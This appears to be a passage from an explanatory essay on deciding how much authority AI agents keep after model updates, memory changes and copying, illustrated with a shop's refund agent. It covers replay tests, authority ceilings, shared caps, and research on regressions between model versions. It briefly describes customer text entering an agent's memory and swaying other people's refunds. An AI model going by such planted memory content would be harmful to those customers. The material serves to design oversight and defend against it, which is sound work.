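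The shop can keep some of the benefits of both learning and a stable record by freezing the agent's working memory for a month while the agent proposes notes. A clerk could then delete the bad notes, and the shop could run the same test requests with and without the remaining notes, as Asawa and colleagues do. The tests should include types of request that the notes don't mention, in case a rule about gift cards has changed how the agent handles requests about kettles. They should leave out the requests that the notes came from, since an agent that has stored the right answer to a question will pass a test that repeats it.

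## Model updates, copies and uneven skill

A shop can stop its agent from learning, but it will probably still want to replace the model when a better one comes out. People change gradually, so a resident who was careful with lumbar punctures on Friday will almost certainly be careful on Monday. An agent can have a different model by then, under the same name and payment system account, and someone has to decide how much of its old record still counts.

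### What the record belongs to

The clerks' approvals of the refund agent's drafts are evidence about one configuration of the agent. If the shop replaces one part of that configuration, the approvals may not be a good guide to the new one.

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that each grant of authority list in advance the changes that leave it in force. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next action, however harmless that action is. Each grant also has a fixed ceiling. A good record can justify letting the agent use more of the authority below the ceiling, but only the user can raise it. The shop's £20 cap could serve as a ceiling, provided the payment system enforces it and the agent can't edit it.

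Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six classes. Five of them would look roughly like this at the shop.

| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions | The agent may decide the same request differently | Run stored requests again |
| A new or altered tool | The same decision may have a different effect | Test the agent and the tool together |
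| A helper agent that does part of the work | The clerks never checked the helper | Give the helper only the permissions its part needs |
| A new stage of the work, such as paying after drafting | The same mistake now costs more | Make a new promotion decision |
| Customers' messages that end up in the agent's memory | One customer's text may affect other people's refunds | Have a clerk approve each note first |

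The fourth row is easy to miss, because the agent itself stays exactly the same.

The shop may also not know that anything has changed. Many companies use a model that runs on its maker's servers. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents' work, warns that such models drift, so running the same text a month later is a new experiment. The shop could run the same 50 requests every morning and look for decisions that differ from the usual ones.

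### Newer models that get old cases wrong

A newer model is usually better on average, but it can still fail at things the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip. One of their examples is a question about the loudest animal on Earth. An older version of the Qwen model answered blue whale, which matches the test's answer key, and the newer version answered howler monkey.

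Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of flips in six updates that raised the average accuracy of small open models. No sign worked for every task. On multiple-choice questions, most flips occurred where the old model had low confidence. On programming tasks, the old model's confidence often predicted flips little better than chance. The shop therefore can't save time by retesting only the requests that were difficult for the old version.

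Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, also tested larger commercial models. Each model graded how well passages answered search queries, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model version.

On one of the two test sets, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade in 55.8% of cases when the instructions asked for a grade directly. Its successor, GPT-5 mini, matched it in 35.6%. When the instructions instead had the model work through a list of questions about each passage, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. The shop has probably refined its agent's instructions to correct the old model's mistakes, so a new model could do worse with those instructions even if it would do better with different ones.

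Total scores also don't show all the correct grades lost in an update. With the direct instructions, GPT-4o mini was right and GPT-5 mini wrong in 28% of all cases, or nearly half of those the older model had got right. The paper calls the 28% a share of the older model's correct grades, but the total score could not then have fallen as far as it did. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored higher overall than version 3.1 but still lost correct grades in 5.7% of cases. The smallest loss was 2.3%, in the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8.

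Returning to an older model can cause a larger loss than updating to a newer one. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7%, while moving back lost 21.8%. An organization that returns to an older model to save money should treat that change as an update too.

Neither study involved agents that use tools or pay refunds, so the percentages don't apply to such agents. But both studies' results make it unsafe to assume that a better average means a better result on every type of request.

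### A retest after a model change

If the shop wants to move its agent to a new model, it can keep the old version running while it tests the new one on stored requests, in a copy of the system where no money moves. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases for this, drawn from everyday work and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change. The new version can word its answers differently as long as it doesn't break a rule that the old one kept.

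Stored requests become outdated when the records they depend on change. For example, if a parcel was missing in March but has since arrived, an agent that checks the delivery record today will get a different result. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay that avoids this problem by giving the new model the tool results from the original case, and that compares its reasoning with the old model's at each step.

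In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use recordings in a similar way to test repairs. In one incident, an agent paid a refund whose amount came from the order number. Their software replays the model's original request from the recording and reruns only the later steps, so a developer can check whether a new cap on payments would have stopped that refund. It gave the right verdict on all six incidents. They wrote the incidents and repairs themselves and used simulated models, so this shows that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would catch.

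A recording also lacks the customer's answer to any question that the new version asks but the old one never did. The shop would have to set those cases aside and have a clerk judge them.

Suppose the shop replays 500 requests and gets these results.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 478 | 7 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 3 |

The old version got 97% right and the new one 98%, but if six of the seven new errors involve gifts returned without a receipt, the new version is worse at those returns. A manager who saw only the totals would miss this and switch. The shop should also run the old version twice on the same requests, since a model can give different answers to the same text. If those two runs differ on half a dozen scattered cases, seven scattered new errors would be little evidence against the new model, though six of the same type would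 still be suspicious.

Comparing only the final decisions can miss differences in how the agent reached them. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists other things a replay can compare, such as which tools the agent used, in what order and with what inputs. If a new version refunds the right customers without opening the delivery record, it got the sample cases right by luck.

Passing the replay doesn't show how the new version will handle next month's requests. When the shop switches to it, it can move the agent down to the "act after approval" rung and then restore its authority one type of request at a time. Checking the first 250 small refunds at 70p each would cost £175 and take under two working days. Gifts without receipts would stay on approval until somebody had fixed the problem and tested the fix.

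Frequent updates make it harder to collect enough clean cases when errors are expensive. Yu and colleagues point out that four versions of Gemini Flash came out within three and a half months in 2026. The shop needs 3,000 clean cases for errors costing £700, and collecting them from large refunds would take 23 weeks. If it adopted every new version, it would never finish, so it would have to skip some updates or keep approving those refunds.

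### Changes approved in advance

Starting again after every small correction to the instructions would be excessive. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has a way to avoid this. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve future changes to an AI device along with the device itself. *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm Foley, describes an earlier final version from December 2024.

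A predetermined change control plan sets out the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

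This suits a manufacturer that controls its own updates. The shop doesn't control its supplier's updates and can't describe an unreleased model, but it can decide in advance which replay results would be good enough.

The shop should be careful about setting lighter rules for "minor" updates, though, because the size of the change in the replay is a better guide than the version number. Both the 2.3% loss and the 28% loss in Yu and colleagues' study came from moving to the next version in the same family.

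### Authority that depends on current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes applying the same idea continuously, not only when someone plans an update. An agent's authority at any moment depends on the evidence that counts at that moment. A test result counts only if it is still valid, which in effect gives it a limited life, and if it applies to the agent's current configuration and circumstances.

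Suppose an evaluation of one model supports an agent's authority to trade shares. If the company replaces that model with one nobody has assessed, the evaluation may no longer apply, even if it was sound. The agent's authority then shrinks unless other evidence is enough to support it, and can recover with new evidence. It can never exceed a ceiling set by the agent's principal. Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier version of this arrangement.

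The agent's authority can also shrink when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested in calm markets. If prices start to swing more than they did in the tests, the agent might have to get human approval for each trade or only make recommendations. A shop could restrict its refund agent in the same way when a new kind of fraud appears.

Approved actions can also become out of date while they wait to be carried out. In another of Shajari's examples, an agent's order waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls, and the system rejects the order because it carries the number of the earlier authorisation. The shop has the same problem because it holds refunds for 24 hours. If a clerk discovers on Saturday morning that the new model misreads receipts, the payment system should check Friday's refunds against Saturday's permissions before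 paying them.

The scheme depends on a list of what each piece of evidence assumes. If nobody recorded that the tests took place in calm markets, the scheme won't respond when volatility rises. Shajari acknowledges that finding missing entries and detecting unknown kinds of change are unsolved problems. The company still has to set its own policy on how much authority the evidence justifies. Shajari tested the scheme only in a simulated trading system, and the test shows that the software can follow the rules but not that the rules prevent harm.

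### One hundred copies of the same agent

A residency programme judges each resident separately, but a company that runs many copies of one agent has no reason to think some are more skilled than others, so a judgement that one copy is good enough applies to all of them. Many copies can therefore make the same mistake at once, even when the average error rate is unchanged.

Suppose a large retailer needs either 100 clerks or 100 copies of an agent to handle refunds. Each day, dishonest customers try a new trick, such as an edited photograph of a broken kettle, once on every clerk or copy. Each clerk has a 1% chance of missing any given trick, independently of the others. The agent also misses 1% of tricks, but all its copies have the same weakness, so either every copy misses a trick or none does. Each miss costs the retailer £20.

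| | 100 clerks | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no misses | 37% | 99% |
| Worst day in a typical year | 5 misses, £100 | 100 misses, £2,000 |
| Chance that everyone misses the trick on a given day | Practically zero | 1% |

The retailer would expect to lose the same amount over a year either way, but with the copies the losses would all fall on three or four days.

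A trial period could easily mislead the retailer. In 60 days the copies would meet 6,000 attempted frauds, and there is a 55% chance that they would catch every one. If they did, and the cases were independent, the usual 95% upper bound on their error rate would be 0.05%. But the copies would have met only 60 different tricks, and the bound for 60 cases is about 4.9%. The clerks would have made about 60 mistakes by then, enough to give the retailer a fairly good idea of their error rate.

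Copies do help when the requests differ from one another. A thousand unrelated requests give the retailer as much information whether one copy handles them all or 100 copies handle ten each. With 100 copies the results come much sooner, but new tricks don't appear any faster.

The example exaggerates the contrast between clerks and copies. Clerks who learned from the same handbook share some weaknesses, and copies may differ because their outputs vary by chance or they have separate memories. But customers who find a trick that works will probably reuse it and tell others, so the copies' worst day could cost more than £2,000.

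Any cap should therefore apply to all the copies together. A shared limit of £500 a day on suspicious types of refund would stop the losses after 25 payments, while a limit of £500 per copy would never be reached. The retailer can also give five copies the payment tool first. These five are no better than the other 95, but a trick that fools them all costs only £100. A shared weakness is also easier to fix than 100 separate ones, because one correction to the instructions reaches every copy, though the correction also needs a retest.

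### Skill that varies by task

When people do a hard task well, their assessors often infer that they can do easier ones. A supervisor who has watched a resident get a needle into a badly curved spine will usually trust that resident with a straight one. This inference is less reliable for AI agents, and so is judging them by their average performance across different kinds of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how well coding agents do the work that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the following estimated rates of success without human intervention.

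| Work | Period | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points, while the two kinds of work differ by 54 points. The periods differ, and the two kinds of work may also differ in how long their tasks are, but knowing only how long a job would take a person would give a manager a poor idea of whether the agent could do it.

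The 46% would be a bad basis for promotion because it is far too low for one kind of work and far too high for the other. It also depends on the mix of tasks, as the refund agent's correction rate does. The score for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, and OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes the same point.

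Even the separate figures aren't enough to decide which rung an agent should be on. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says in a summary line that agents "fail 75%" of the serving-code tasks, but some of those may be tasks that an agent finished with a little help. Such an agent could still be useful on the "draft" rung, where an engineer reviews all its code. The 79% on training-run checks may be too low for an agent to act alone. The other 21% may be mostly false alarms, which waste someone's time, or faults that the agent missed, in which case an expensive training run could go wrong while nobody is watching.

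Human competence varies too. In the British gastroscopy data, variation from case to case was larger than variation between trainees. A good researcher may never have written serving code. OpenAI's figures don't compare agents with people, so they can't show that agents are more uneven. Hospitals already grant surgeons privileges for particular procedures, and that practice needs little adjustment for agents.

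The choice of test cases needs adjusting. The newer Qwen model was better on average but still got the blue whale wrong, so the shop should test plenty of ordinary requests even if its agent does well on the hard ones. It should also count errors separately for each type of request.

Dividing the work too finely leaves too few cases of each type. The shop could start with broad types and split one when errors cluster in one part of it, as they did for gifts without receipts. It may also make sense to divide a single job into stages. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it and tests the repair, then asks an engineer whether to put the repair into use. Claude needs approval only for the last step, where a mistake would affect other people's work.
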